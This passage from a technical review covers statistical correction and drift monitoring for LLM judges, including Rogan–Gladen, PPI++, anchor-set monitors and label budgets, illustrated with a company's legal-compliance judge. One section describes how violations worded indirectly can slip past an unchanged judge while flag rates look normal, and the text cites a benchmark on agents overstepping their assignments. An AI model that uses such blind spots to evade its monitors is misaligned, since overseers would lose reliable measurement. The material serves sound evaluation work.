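where f is the flagged share among n replies, Sp and Se are specificity and sensitivity, and the labelled set contains c compliant replies and k violations. With 10,000 scored replies and 200 old labels, 40 of them violations, the 95% interval around 8.2% runs from 4.4% to 12.1%. About nine tenths of the variance comes from the specificity term, so scoring more replies would barely narrow the interval. The interval covers sampling error only. If the specificity has fallen to 0.90, the true rate of 2.5% lies outside it.

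With very few labels, the correction can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, the specificity estimate used only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. Software often replaces negative rates with zero, which hides the problem.

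The correction also fails when the judge misses most violations. In one case in *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines judges of AI agents that handle transactions, the judge flagged nothing, and no correction can recover a rate from that. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.20 flags 10% of outputs, the corrected rate is 50% at a specificity of 1, 33% at 0.95 and zero at 0.90. A rate from such a judge is therefore an undercount only if false alarms are rare, although *Catching One in Five* concludes that any such rate is an undercount.

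### When only the base rate has changed

Sharing one calibration set lets the company estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity once and apply them to every later assistant without new labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that this works when the base rate of violations changes but the judge's error rates don't. Other common corrections fail in this case because they reuse a quantity that depends on the old base rate.

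If violations fall from 20% of replies to 5% while the judge's sensitivity stays at 0.90 and its specificity at 0.95, the judge will flag 9.3% of replies.

| Method | What it takes from the old labels | Estimate (truth: 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw flagged share | Nothing | 9.3% |
| Difference correction | Violation rate minus flagged share | 7.3% |
| Conditional correction | Share of violations among flagged and among unflagged replies | 9.9% |
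| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 5.0% |

The conditional correction does worse than no correction because 82% of flagged replies were violations under the old assistant, but only 49% are under the new one. The paper's simulation shows the same pattern. With the true rate in the new data held at 50% and the rate in the labelled data varied from 25% to 75%, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased throughout.

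The paper acknowledges that the result depends on stable error rates, which a new assistant's style or length of reply could change.

### When the judge's errors differ between generators

If the company applies the old sensitivity and specificity to an assistant on which they have changed, the corrected rate is wrong by

(v × change in sensitivity − (1 − v) × change in specificity) / J,

where v is the new assistant's true rate and J comes from the old labels. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives this formula. In the 12% example it gives 0.975 × 0.05 / 0.85 = 5.7 percentage points, which is the gap between 2.5% and 8.2%.

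The top of the fraction is the change in the flagged share that comes from the judge's altered behaviour. The correction divides by J because an imperfect judge shrinks real differences. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show that if a judge has the same error rates on two models, the difference it measures is J times the true one. With a J of 0.50, a true difference of 10 points shows up as 5, and dividing by J restores it. But the division enlarges spurious differences by the same factor. Suppose the base rate is 5% and specificity falls by just two points, which raises the flagged share by 1.9 points:

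| J | Error in the corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2.2 points |
| 0.50 | 3.8 points |
| 0.20 | 9.5 points |
| 0.10 | 19 points |

Fiedler used the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro to test how much this matters. Two generators, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the same questions. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each answer's reasoning with the final choice removed and decided whether it led to the right answer. The target was the share of answers that were right, so sensitivity here means the fraction of right answers that the judge accepted. J is the same whichever label counts as positive.

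The calibration labels came from a random third of the questions. The shared correction used error rates measured on Qwen's answers for both generators, as a company would if it reused an old assistant's calibration for a new one. All differences in the table are Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's.

| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen | True difference | Raw difference | Shared correction |
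|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 | +0.048 | −0.115 | −0.218 |
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.089 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.003 | −0.038 | −0.057 |
| Law, Mistral Large | 0.14 | 0.18 | +0.026 | +0.025 | +0.126 |
| Law, Gemma 4 | 0.39 | 0.49 | +0.026 | −0.040 | −0.081 |
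| Engineering, Mistral Large | 0.34 | 0.45 | +0.012 | +0.093 | +0.208 |
| Engineering, Gemma 4 | 0.37 | 0.43 | +0.012 | +0.012 | +0.029 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was slightly more accurate than Qwen, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from −0.493 to −0.194. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's right answers and 74.6% of Gemma 3's. The raw difference therefore already had the wrong sign, and dividing it by 0.38 made it 2.6 times larger. The other judge also accepted 74.6% of Gemma 3's right answers, which suggests that the cause was in the answers themselves. Perhaps some of them gave too little reasoning once the final choice was removed.

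In biology, J differed between the generators by 0.29 and 0.35, and both intervals excluded zero, which was a clear warning that a shared correction might mislead. There was no such warning in maths, where J was moderate to good and the intervals for its difference included zero under both judges. The shared correction still made Gemma 3 look worse, with intervals that excluded zero, although the two generators were practically tied.

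J did not reveal these problems partly because it combines sensitivity and specificity. Mistral Large accepted 88.7% of Gemma 3's right maths answers and 94.7% of Qwen's, a sensitivity gap whose interval (−0.099 to −0.021) excludes zero. Specificity was measured much less precisely because there were fewer wrong answers, and this widened the interval for J. In engineering, Mistral Large's specificity was 16 points lower on Gemma 3, but its sensitivity was 5 points higher, so J again showed no clear difference. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would have exposed both problems, but not the maths error under Gemma 4, where neither gap was clearly different from zero.

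A compliance judge could have the same J on two assistants but different error rates, so using one assistant's error rates for the other could give the wrong violation rate. If sensitivity rises from 0.90 on the first assistant to 0.95 on the second while specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.90, J stays at 0.85. A flagged share of 12% on the second assistant then means a violation rate of 2.4%, but the first assistant's error rates would give 8.2%.

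In all eight comparisons, the shared correction gave a difference further from the truth than the raw difference. The true differences were at most five points, so the correction's division had little real difference to restore and a lot of spurious difference to enlarge. This result doesn't justify using raw flagged shares, because the raw figures for single models could be far off. In law, Mistral Large judged 72% of Gemma 3's answers right when only 33% were. The shared correction brought the estimate down to 35%, although the interval ran from 0 to 65%. The raw comparison in law was accurate only because the judge overrated both generators by the same amount.

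### Labels from each generator

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, avoids borrowed error rates by using labels from the assistant the company wants to measure. It takes the flagged share of all that assistant's replies and adds the average difference between label and verdict in a random labelled sample:

estimate = flagged share of all replies + (violation rate in the sample − flagged share of the sample).

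Suppose the lawyers label 200 of the new assistant's replies and find 6 violations (3%), while the judge flagged 25 of the 200 (12.5%). If the judge flagged 12% of replies overall, the estimate is 12% + 3% − 12.5% = 2.5%. The calculation doesn't use the judge's sensitivity or specificity, so it doesn't matter whether they have changed. If the judge gives scores instead of flags, the company adds the audit's mean residual to the average score.

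A refinement called PPI++ controls how much the judge contributes:

estimate = violation rate in the sample + λ × (flagged share of all replies − flagged share of the sample).

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the λ that gives the smallest variance. When the judge has scored far more replies than the lawyers have labelled, it is approximately

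λ = v(1 − v) × J / (f(1 − f)).

In the example, λ is about 0.2, so the estimate is 2.9%, with an interval from about 1% to 5%. The interval excludes the 8.2% from the shared correction.

As J falls towards zero, so does λ, and the estimate relies increasingly on the lawyers' labels. Rogan–Gladen instead divides by the shrinking J. The table applies the variance formulas from Chen and colleagues to a base rate of 5%, with 200 labelled replies from the new assistant and a very large number of scored replies. Both judges have a specificity of 0.95.

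| Method | Standard error, sensitivity 0.90 | Standard error, sensitivity 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' labels alone | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| PPI | 1.6 points | 2.1 points |
| PPI++ | 1.2 points | 1.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.9 points | 16 points |

Even with the better judge, Rogan–Gladen is less precise than ignoring the judge and reporting the share of violations among the 200 labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* found the same on Chatbot Arena, where none of seven judges was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. So the reason to use Rogan–Gladen is that it can reuse old labels. If the company has fresh labels from each assistant, PPI++ is better.

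Chen and colleagues compared the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using a tenth of the votes as labels. The average width of the 90% intervals for the win rate was 0.27 to 0.30 with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen. Because a win rate must lie between 0 and 1, the Rogan–Gladen intervals give almost no information about it.

PPI++ also did better than the shared correction in Fiedler's results. With the same total number of labels, half from each generator, it estimated the maths difference at −0.009 and −0.008 under the two judges, while the true difference was +0.003. It was closer to the truth than the shared correction in seven of the eight comparisons.

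In biology, PPI++ got the direction right but overshot, estimating +0.149 with one judge and +0.137 with the other when the true value was +0.048. Fiedler attributes this to the poor judges. An unlucky split of the questions is a likelier cause, because PPI++ is nearly unbiased on a random sample however bad the judge is, although a poor judge can't help correct the error from an unlucky split. Both estimates used the same labelled questions and were too high by similar amounts.

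PPI++ can't avoid the cost of new labels by reusing old ones. Fiedler proves that when the labels come from another generator, only λ = 1/J gives the right answer, and this value turns PPI++ into Rogan–Gladen. The division by J therefore comes from reusing another generator's labels, not from the particular formula.

At a base rate of 5%, estimating the violation rate to within two percentage points takes about 270 labels with PPI++ and the better judge, compared with about 456 without a judge. The company needs a new set of labels for each assistant it measures, so ten assistants would take about 2,700 labels.

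### A correction fitted on five labelled generators

A company that has run several assistants may already have labelled outputs from each. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses such labels to estimate a new model's error rate without labelling any of its outputs.

Fourteen models served as both generators and judges. The generators wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the judges decided whether each piece of feedback was valid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback. If invalid feedback counts as the violation, most judges had a specificity above 0.96 and a sensitivity below 0.25.

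The method assumes that each judge has one pair of error rates for all generators. If a generator's feedback is valid with probability g, and a judge accepts valid feedback with probability a and rejects invalid feedback with probability b, then

share the judge accepts = g × a + (1 − g) × (1 − b).

Fourteen judges and fourteen generators give 196 observed shares, from which the method estimates 42 unknowns: one g for each generator, and an a and a b for each judge. The shares alone can't determine these unknowns, because lenient judges and good generators produce similar shares. The fit therefore also penalizes departures from the values obtained from human labels for the labelled generators, with the heaviest penalty on b. To assess a new generator, the researchers run all the judges on its outputs, add a row of shares and fit again.

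Jain and colleagues had human labels for the outputs of six generators, so they could fit their method on some generators and test it on the rest. With no labelled generators, the largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback averaged 15.8 percentage points. With one labelled generator, the method matched the best scheme for combining the judges' votes, and with five, the error was 1.2 points.

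The last figure is less impressive than it looks. Five of the six generators had between 92.8% and 95.4% valid feedback, so guessing that each generator matches the average of the other five would miss by only 2.3 points on average. Fitting on five generators leaves only one for testing, so the "largest" error is an average of six single errors. The researchers also tuned the penalty weights by grid search, and these six generators were the only ones with labels to tune on. Still, guessing would miss GPT-4, the weakest generator, by 7 points, while the method's worst result with five labelled generators was below the best voting scheme's error of 4.4 points.

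This method is a compromise between using one shared calibration set and collecting fresh labels for every assistant. Labels from five generators make the estimate less dependent on any one generator's quirks, and *Balanced Accuracy* likewise recommends including several models' responses when testing a judge. But the method still assumes that the judges' error rates carry over to the new generator, which Jain and colleagues call a strong assumption. Using many judges offers limited protection, since about a quarter of the invalid feedback was missed by all fourteen. The initial labelling also took considerable time, about 200 person-hours for five of the six generators, or 40 per generator.

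*Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) relaxes the assumption that every model needs the same correction, for judges that compare two responses. It uses features such as length and formatting to predict where a judge departs from human preferences, so a new model that writes longer responses can get a different correction from the old ones.

The letting company could use its old labels more simply, by calculating sensitivity and specificity separately for each past assistant. If sensitivity was always about 0.90 but specificity ranged from 0.90 to 0.96, a flagged share of 12% would correspond to a violation rate between 2.5% and 9.3%. The next assistant could fall outside this range, but reporting the range is more honest than reporting the single figure from pooled labels.

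If the lawyers can label a few of the new assistant's replies, limiting the range of the judge's possible error rates can improve the violation-rate estimate made from those labels. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate a model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, and keep the error rates within 75% intervals calculated from the labelled outputs. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. Limits that exclude the true error rates bias the result, so a company that based its limits on past assistants would need to set them wide.

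### What to report beside a corrected rate

A corrected rate on its own hides how much of it depends on borrowed error rates. For the 12% example, the company could report:

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Flagged share | 12% of 10,000 replies |
| Source of the labels | 200 replies from the old assistant, none from the new one |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 (36 of 40 violations) |
| Specificity | 0.95 (152 of 160 compliant replies) |
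| J | 0.85 |
| Corrected rate | 8.2% (95% interval 4.4% to 12.1%) |
| Corrected rate if specificity is 0.90 | 2.5% |

The counts matter because a specificity estimated from three labels looks the same as one estimated from three hundred. The last row shows how much the answer depends on an assumption that nobody has checked for the new assistant. If the regulator's limit were 5%, the two corrected rates would lead to opposite conclusions, and the company would need labels from the new assistant before claiming either.

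Reporting the raw and corrected rates together also shows how much the correction changed the estimate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports both for a judge that decided whether two reviewers had made the same criticism of a scientific paper. The judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, so the correction lowers a raw rate of 6% to 3.3% but barely changes a raw rate of 20%.

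Which figure to put first depends on where the error rates came from. *ScopeBench* (2026), which measures how often AI agents overstep the limits of their assignment, leads with the uncorrected estimate and treats the corrected one as a sensitivity analysis. Its judge flags too much, so the headline figure is probably too high, but automatic checks confirm some of the violations and give a lower bound that doesn't depend on the judge. The letting company has no such checks for legal advice. If its only labels come from the old assistant, it should lead with the raw share, described as the share of replies the judge flagged, and give the corrected rates as a range. If it has a random labelled sample from the new assistant, it can lead with the PPI++ estimate.

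For a comparison of two assistants, Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J with a confidence interval. The maths and engineering results are a reason to report the differences in sensitivity and specificity too. If both assistants answered the same tenant questions, the interval for the difference in violation rates should come from resampling questions and keeping each pair of replies together, because hard questions affect both assistants. If the corrected rates are within a few points of each other and the labels come from only one assistant, the company shouldn't say which assistant breaks the rule more often.

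## Deciding when to recalibrate, and telling judge drift from model drift

Every audit takes the lawyers' time, so the letting company has to decide when to run one. No published study appears to have tested a fixed interval for recalibrating a language-model judge. *Causal Judge Evaluation* recommends repeating the audit for each new system, time window or group of users, but its experiments compare different systems rather than different dates.

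Recalibrating at fixed intervals is common where outcomes arrive without anyone having to label them. *Confidence-Aware Multi-Field Model Calibration* (2024) describes an advertising platform that refits its calibration from its own logs at intervals as short as 30 minutes. QRISK, which predicts a patient's risk of heart disease and stroke, gets yearly updates, according to *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*. The letting company has no such supply, because a reply gets a label only if a lawyer reads it.

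### How calibration decays in clinical models

The longest records of calibration decay come from medicine. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, fitted seven models to 2003 admissions at US veterans' hospitals and tested them on patients from the next nine years. The models ranked patients about as well as before, but they increasingly overpredicted the risk of kidney injury. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports that the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the same period. The overprediction grew in the regression models but stayed small in the machine-learning ones, so calibration decayed at different rates even on the same patients.

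EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, drifted further. In British and Irish data from 2001 to 2011, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The gap between predicted and actual mortality grew from 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points.

In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) recalibrated only when a detector found that calibration was getting worse. They trained three models on operations from 2013 and followed the models through 2023. After each alarm, they used a statistical test on data from recent patients to choose among leaving the model alone, correcting its intercept, refitting an intercept and slope (as Platt scaling does), and fitting a more flexible curve.

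| Model | Recalibrations | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 2 | 2014, 2018 |
| Readmission | 6 | 2014 (twice), 2017, 2018, 2020 (twice) |
| Pneumonia | 4 | 2014, 2016, 2020 (twice) |

A yearly schedule would have required 30 recalibrations instead of 12 and still have been too slow in 2014 and 2020. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020), where Davis works, describes predefined schedules as inefficient and sometimes detrimental.

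A judge can be checked often without being refitted each time. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* used lung transplant data, and its test indicated no update at 12 of 24 quarterly checks. Every updating strategy did better than never updating, and correcting only the intercept did at least as well as refitting both intercept and slope. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* also found that the intercept drifted between 2010 and 2020 while the slope stayed stable. For a judge, the equivalent repair is to add one constant to the log-odds.

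The clinical rates of decay don't apply to a compliance judge, because hospital populations mostly change gradually, whereas a company can replace its assistant overnight. The more useful lesson is to check calibration regularly and refit only when a check fails. The checks should also cover each group separately. In the surgical study, recalibrating on all patients together improved the pneumonia model's accuracy for both Black and White patients but didn't close the gap that had opened between them. A map refitted on all replies could likewise remain less accurate for the Spanish ones.

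### Changes that should trigger a check

The company knows the dates of most changes that could upset its calibration. They don't all require new labels.

| Change | Old labels | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New assistant | Correct, but describe the old assistant's replies | Audit with fresh labels |
| New judge version or prompt | Still correct | Rescore the labelled replies and refit the map |
| New wording of the rule | Wrong wherever the meaning changed | Relabel the affected replies, then rescore them all |
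| New language or group of users | Say little about the new group | Audit that group separately |
| New filter before the judge | Correct, but include replies the filter now removes | Drop those replies and refit |

The last trigger is easy to overlook. *Lost in the Funnel* (2026) describes a production advertising system in which calibration error rose four- to fivefold between the model's output and the auction that used its scores. The model hadn't changed, but the steps in between had selected some candidates and dropped others. If the letting company adds a filter that blocks every reply containing "you should sue", the high-scoring replies that remain will include fewer real violations than before.

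Switching to a new judge takes computing time but no lawyers' time, as long as the labelled replies still resemble current traffic. It is therefore worth keeping every labelled reply in full, with the question that prompted it.

### How much adjacent judge versions differ

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared neighbouring models in two families on the same judging tasks. Each step between MiniMax releases from M2 to M2.7 changed accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points, and none of the nine comparisons was statistically significant. Among the Qwen3 models, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a reliable gain. They note that they didn't measure calibration, which can change even when accuracy doesn't.

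Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The last column shows how much more the top-scoring 30% of proposals changed between versions than between two runs of the same version.

| Version change | Change in average score, in standard deviations | Share of top 30% replaced | Beyond repeat runs |
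|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (could be chance) | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

The average score is a poor measure of how much worse a judge has become. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments differed between proposals. Rewording the prompt partly restored the variation in scores, and the problem didn't occur when the model reviewed code. A company also can't assume that newer judges are stricter. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, but DeepSeek's "pro" model was more lenient than its "flash" model.

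Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new judge version with about 200 calls on fixed items before it goes live. If the scores have collapsed, the company should withhold it. If the items' rank order has changed, the company should rescore everything or keep the old judge, and if only the average has moved, it should recalibrate. Zhang and Yang chose the test's thresholds after seeing much of their data, and small item sets can mislead. Scores from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 fell on opposite sides of the decision threshold 12.5% of the time on 48 fixed items, but 33% of the time on the larger pool.

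The warning about changes in how the judge ranks replies applies to translating old scores into new ones. A company with human labels doesn't need that translation, because it can fit the new judge's scores directly to the labels. For calibration, a new ranking is a problem only if the new judge is worse at separating violations from compliant replies.

A judge's verdicts still vary somewhat when the company pins it to one version. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that the number of items whose verdicts changed across repeated runs differed about 40-fold between judges. Before setting an alarm threshold, the company should score its fixed items several times with the unchanged judge to learn how much its verdicts normally vary.

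### Li's anchor-set monitor

Providers sometimes change a model without announcing it. If the share of flagged replies then jumps, the company can't tell from the scores alone whether the assistant or the judge has changed. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, separates the two with an anchor set, a collection of items with fixed human labels that the judge rescores repeatedly. The items never change, so only a change in the judge can change their scores.

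In Li's main monitor, a cheap judge scores every item in the live stream, and a stronger judge scores a sample, 30% in the main configuration. The monitor raises an alarm if the stronger judge's average score falls too far for any combination of topic and quality measure.

The anchor process runs alongside it. After every fifth item, the strong judge rescores one of 200 anchors chosen at random, and the software computes

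gap = (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2,

which always lies between 0 and 1. The baseline is the average gap over the whole anchor set before monitoring starts. To detect falling scores, the software keeps a running evidence total that starts at 1, and after each anchor it multiplies the total by

1 + bet × (baseline − gap).

A second total with the sign reversed detects rising scores. The software sets the size of each bet using only the anchors before it.

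With a baseline of 0.50 and a bet of 1, a gap of 0.40 multiplies the first total by 1.10, and a gap of 0.55 multiplies it by 0.95. If the judge hasn't changed, the gaps average 0.50 and the expected multiplier is 1, so the total doesn't tend to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the total ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The company can check the total after every anchor without raising that risk, which isn't true of an ordinary significance test. With one score and two directions, an alarm at 20 limits the overall false alarm rate to 10%, the limit Li used.

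Suppose a new version of the judge gives scores 0.10 lower on average, so the average gap falls to 0.45. If every gap were exactly 0.45, the total would grow by 5% per anchor and pass 20 after 62 anchors, or about 310 live items. Real gaps vary, so detection takes longer with the same bet.

The verdict is "judge" if the anchors trigger an alarm before the main monitor does, or within a set number of items after it (the guard window). The verdict is "system" if the main monitor triggers an alarm and the anchors trigger none by the end of that window.

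Li tested this on quality ratings of assistant responses (HelpSteer2) and summaries (TL;DR), using simulated streams of 1,200 items with the change after the first 300. The two real changes were a switch of judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, and a stricter prompt with the judge model unchanged.

| Result | Assistant responses | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| New version detected, 200 anchors, one per 5 items | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 |
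| New version detected, 150 anchors, one per 8 items | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| New version detected, 50 anchors, one per 20 items | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt blamed on the judge, window of 300 items | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| False alarms on unchanged streams, anchor monitor | 3% | 3% |
| False alarms on unchanged streams, rolling z-test | 75% | 67% |

The rolling z-test, which Li calls the industry default, compares recent gaps with the baseline at the 5% level every time a new anchor arrives, so the overall chance of a false alarm grows with each test.

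The 60 of 60 result comes from repeated simulations of a single version change, so it shows how reliably the monitor detects that change, not how it would handle others. Li reports the same detection rate as 97% in a comparison with other detectors, probably because two of the 60 alarms came before the change. The monitor also never attributed the version change to the system, partly because the new version gave higher scores and the main monitor reacts only to falling ones.

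The stricter prompt is a harder test because it lowered most scores and could set off both alarms. With a window of 50 items instead of 300, correct verdicts on assistant responses fell from 110 to 91. In half of the 120 runs the assistant had also become worse, and Li still counts a verdict of "judge" as correct in those runs. A company that gets a "judge" verdict should therefore fix the judge and then check the assistant.

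With too few anchors, a monitor can mistake judge drift for a change in the system, which can be worse than raising no alarm. Li tested this by artificially lowering the judge's scores while leaving the system unchanged. With 50 anchors, at one per 20 items, the monitor attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs. The main configuration avoided this error at about 64% of the cost of having the strong judge score every item.

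If the company knows when the judge changed, it can rescore all 200 anchors at once and compare each new score with the old one, without waiting for evidence to build up. It needs human labels only to tell whether the new scores are better or worse. Those labels go out of date when the lawyers change how they read the rule, so the lawyers should relabel a few anchors from time to time.

### When an unchanged judge misreads a new assistant

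Anchors detect only changes in the judge, and the main monitor treats the strong judge's scores as correct. Both can therefore miss the error when an unchanged judge scores a new assistant incorrectly.

| What happened | Anchors | Main monitor | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge changed | Alarm | Possible alarm | Judge |
| More violations, and the judge catches them | Quiet | Alarm | System |
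| More violations, but the judge misses them | Quiet | Quiet | None |
| A harmless new style that the judge dislikes | Quiet | Alarm | System |

The third row describes the most dangerous case. Suppose 5% of the old assistant's replies break the rule, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. It flags 9.25% of replies. The new assistant breaks the rule twice as often, but it words its advice so indirectly that the judge's sensitivity falls to 0.475. The judge still flags 9.25%. In 10,000 replies, missed violations rise from 50 to 525, while the anchors and the flag rate look the same as before.

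In the fourth row, the company could roll back a good assistant. More anchors wouldn't help in either case, because the anchors are old replies. Someone has to label replies from the new assistant.

The company could also apply Li's running total to those labels, using each fresh label's residual in place of the gap. The same mathematics applies because residuals average zero while the map is right. The company could then test the map after every label instead of waiting for a full batch. Li didn't test this use, and it would miss errors that cancel out, as the mean-residual test does.

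### Updating the map after every label

A single refit may not last if the judge or the assistant keeps changing. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) simulated clinical models that developers kept retraining. One round of Platt scaling improved calibration but couldn't maintain it through later updates.

Gupta and Ramdas (2023), in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, instead update the map after each new label. They start with the raw scores (a = 1 and b = 0) and adjust a and b slightly each time to reduce the log loss. A second step, called tracking, sorts the corrected scores into ten bins and replaces each score with the share of violations among earlier replies in its bin. If 85% of earlier replies with corrected scores between 0.70 and 0.80 were violations, the next reply in that bin gets 0.85.

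The method comes with a guarantee that holds however the data change. If the raw scores stay between 0.01 and 0.99, its total log loss over T labels exceeds that of the best fixed Platt map by at most

2 × (e^B + 10B) × ln T + 1,

where B is at least 1 and no smaller than the square root of a² + b² for that best map. The guarantee means little for a company with few labels. In the earlier example, where violations fell from 20% to 5%, the right map had a = 1 and b = −1.56, so B is 1.85. With 1,000 labels, the bound allows an extra log loss of 0.34 per reply. Always answering 0.05 at a base rate of 5% gives a log loss of only 0.20.

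Gupta and Ramdas sorted four public datasets so that the data drifted, for example by ordering a bank's customers roughly by age. The online map was better calibrated than a fixed one, and tracking improved it further. But a map refitted at regular intervals on all the labels so far did almost as well on these datasets, and fell well behind only in some artificial drifts. A company whose lawyers label in batches can therefore refit after each batch and lose little calibration.

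### Late and selective labels

Gupta and Ramdas assume that every earlier label is available when the next score arrives. In practice, labels arrive late, and some replies never get one.

Suppose the company updates its map with labels from tenants' complaints. Of 100 replies scored 0.30, 30 are violations, so the score is right. Tenants complain about half of the violations and a tenth of the compliant replies, which gives the lawyers 15 violations and 7 compliant replies to label. The updated map therefore converts a score of 0.30 to a 68% chance of violation, and more complaints of this kind reinforce the error.

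*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) found in simulations that calibration estimates can be biased when the chance of getting a label depends on the outcome, as it does with complaints. When that chance depends only on information the model already uses, calibration estimates stay correct but discrimination estimates may be wrong. For instance, if the lawyers label only replies scored above 0.50, the map can be right for those replies, but the judge will seem to catch every violation. The study's remedy is to label some cases at random and weight the results.

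The bias can be large. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), 23.4% of the labels in one stream were missing. Using only the verified labels understated sensitivity by 47 percentage points and overstated specificity by 22.5. Filling the gaps with scores recalibrated on the available labels brought both errors below 1 point. In another test, this removed only part of the bias once labels arrived late. The method also depends on the recalibrated scores being right for the unlabelled cases, and the company doesn't know whether they are for a new assistant.

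According to a result in *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) for monitors that, like Li's, allow checks at any time, late labels are harmless only if the delay is unrelated to the outcome. Legal review often breaks that condition. If one lawyer can clear a compliant reply in a day but suspected violations wait two weeks for a second opinion, a map refitted after the first week will be based on data with almost no violations. The company should wait until the whole batch has labels before it refits.

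### A label budget for one year

Suppose the company releases six new versions of its assistant in a year and audits each one. Two of them fail.

| Item | Labels |
|---|---|
| Six audits of 100 replies | 600 |
| Two refits with 200 more replies each | 400 |
| Total | 1,000 |

By the earlier formula, an audit of 100 replies at a base rate of 5% has an 80% chance of detecting a bias of about 0.06. If two releases each have a bias of that size, the chance of detecting both is 64%. If the map is right for the other four releases, there is still a 19% chance that at least one of them fails its audit by bad luck and the company collects 200 labels it didn't need.

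Each failed audit leaves the company with 300 labelled replies from the new assistant. At a base rate of 5%, about 15 of them are violations, which is enough to adjust the map's constant but not its slope. To adjust the slope as well, the company would need to draw more of the extra 200 replies from those with high scores.

The budget has no line for judge changes because the company can rescore replies the lawyers have already labelled, and two past audits supply 200 of these anchors. A second language would cost more, because auditing Spanish replies separately at every release would add 600 labels a year, even with no failures.

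The same 1,000 labels could instead be split into four quarterly audits of 250, each more precise. But a faulty assistant released the day after an audit would run for three months before the next one. With six releases spread over the year, auditing each release already means a check about every two months. A company that releases only once a year should add checks in between, because tenants' questions and the law can change without a release. The right interval depends on how much unnoticed error the company can accept. At 10,000 replies a month, a two-percentage-point rise in the violation rate that goes unnoticed for three months means 600 extra violations.
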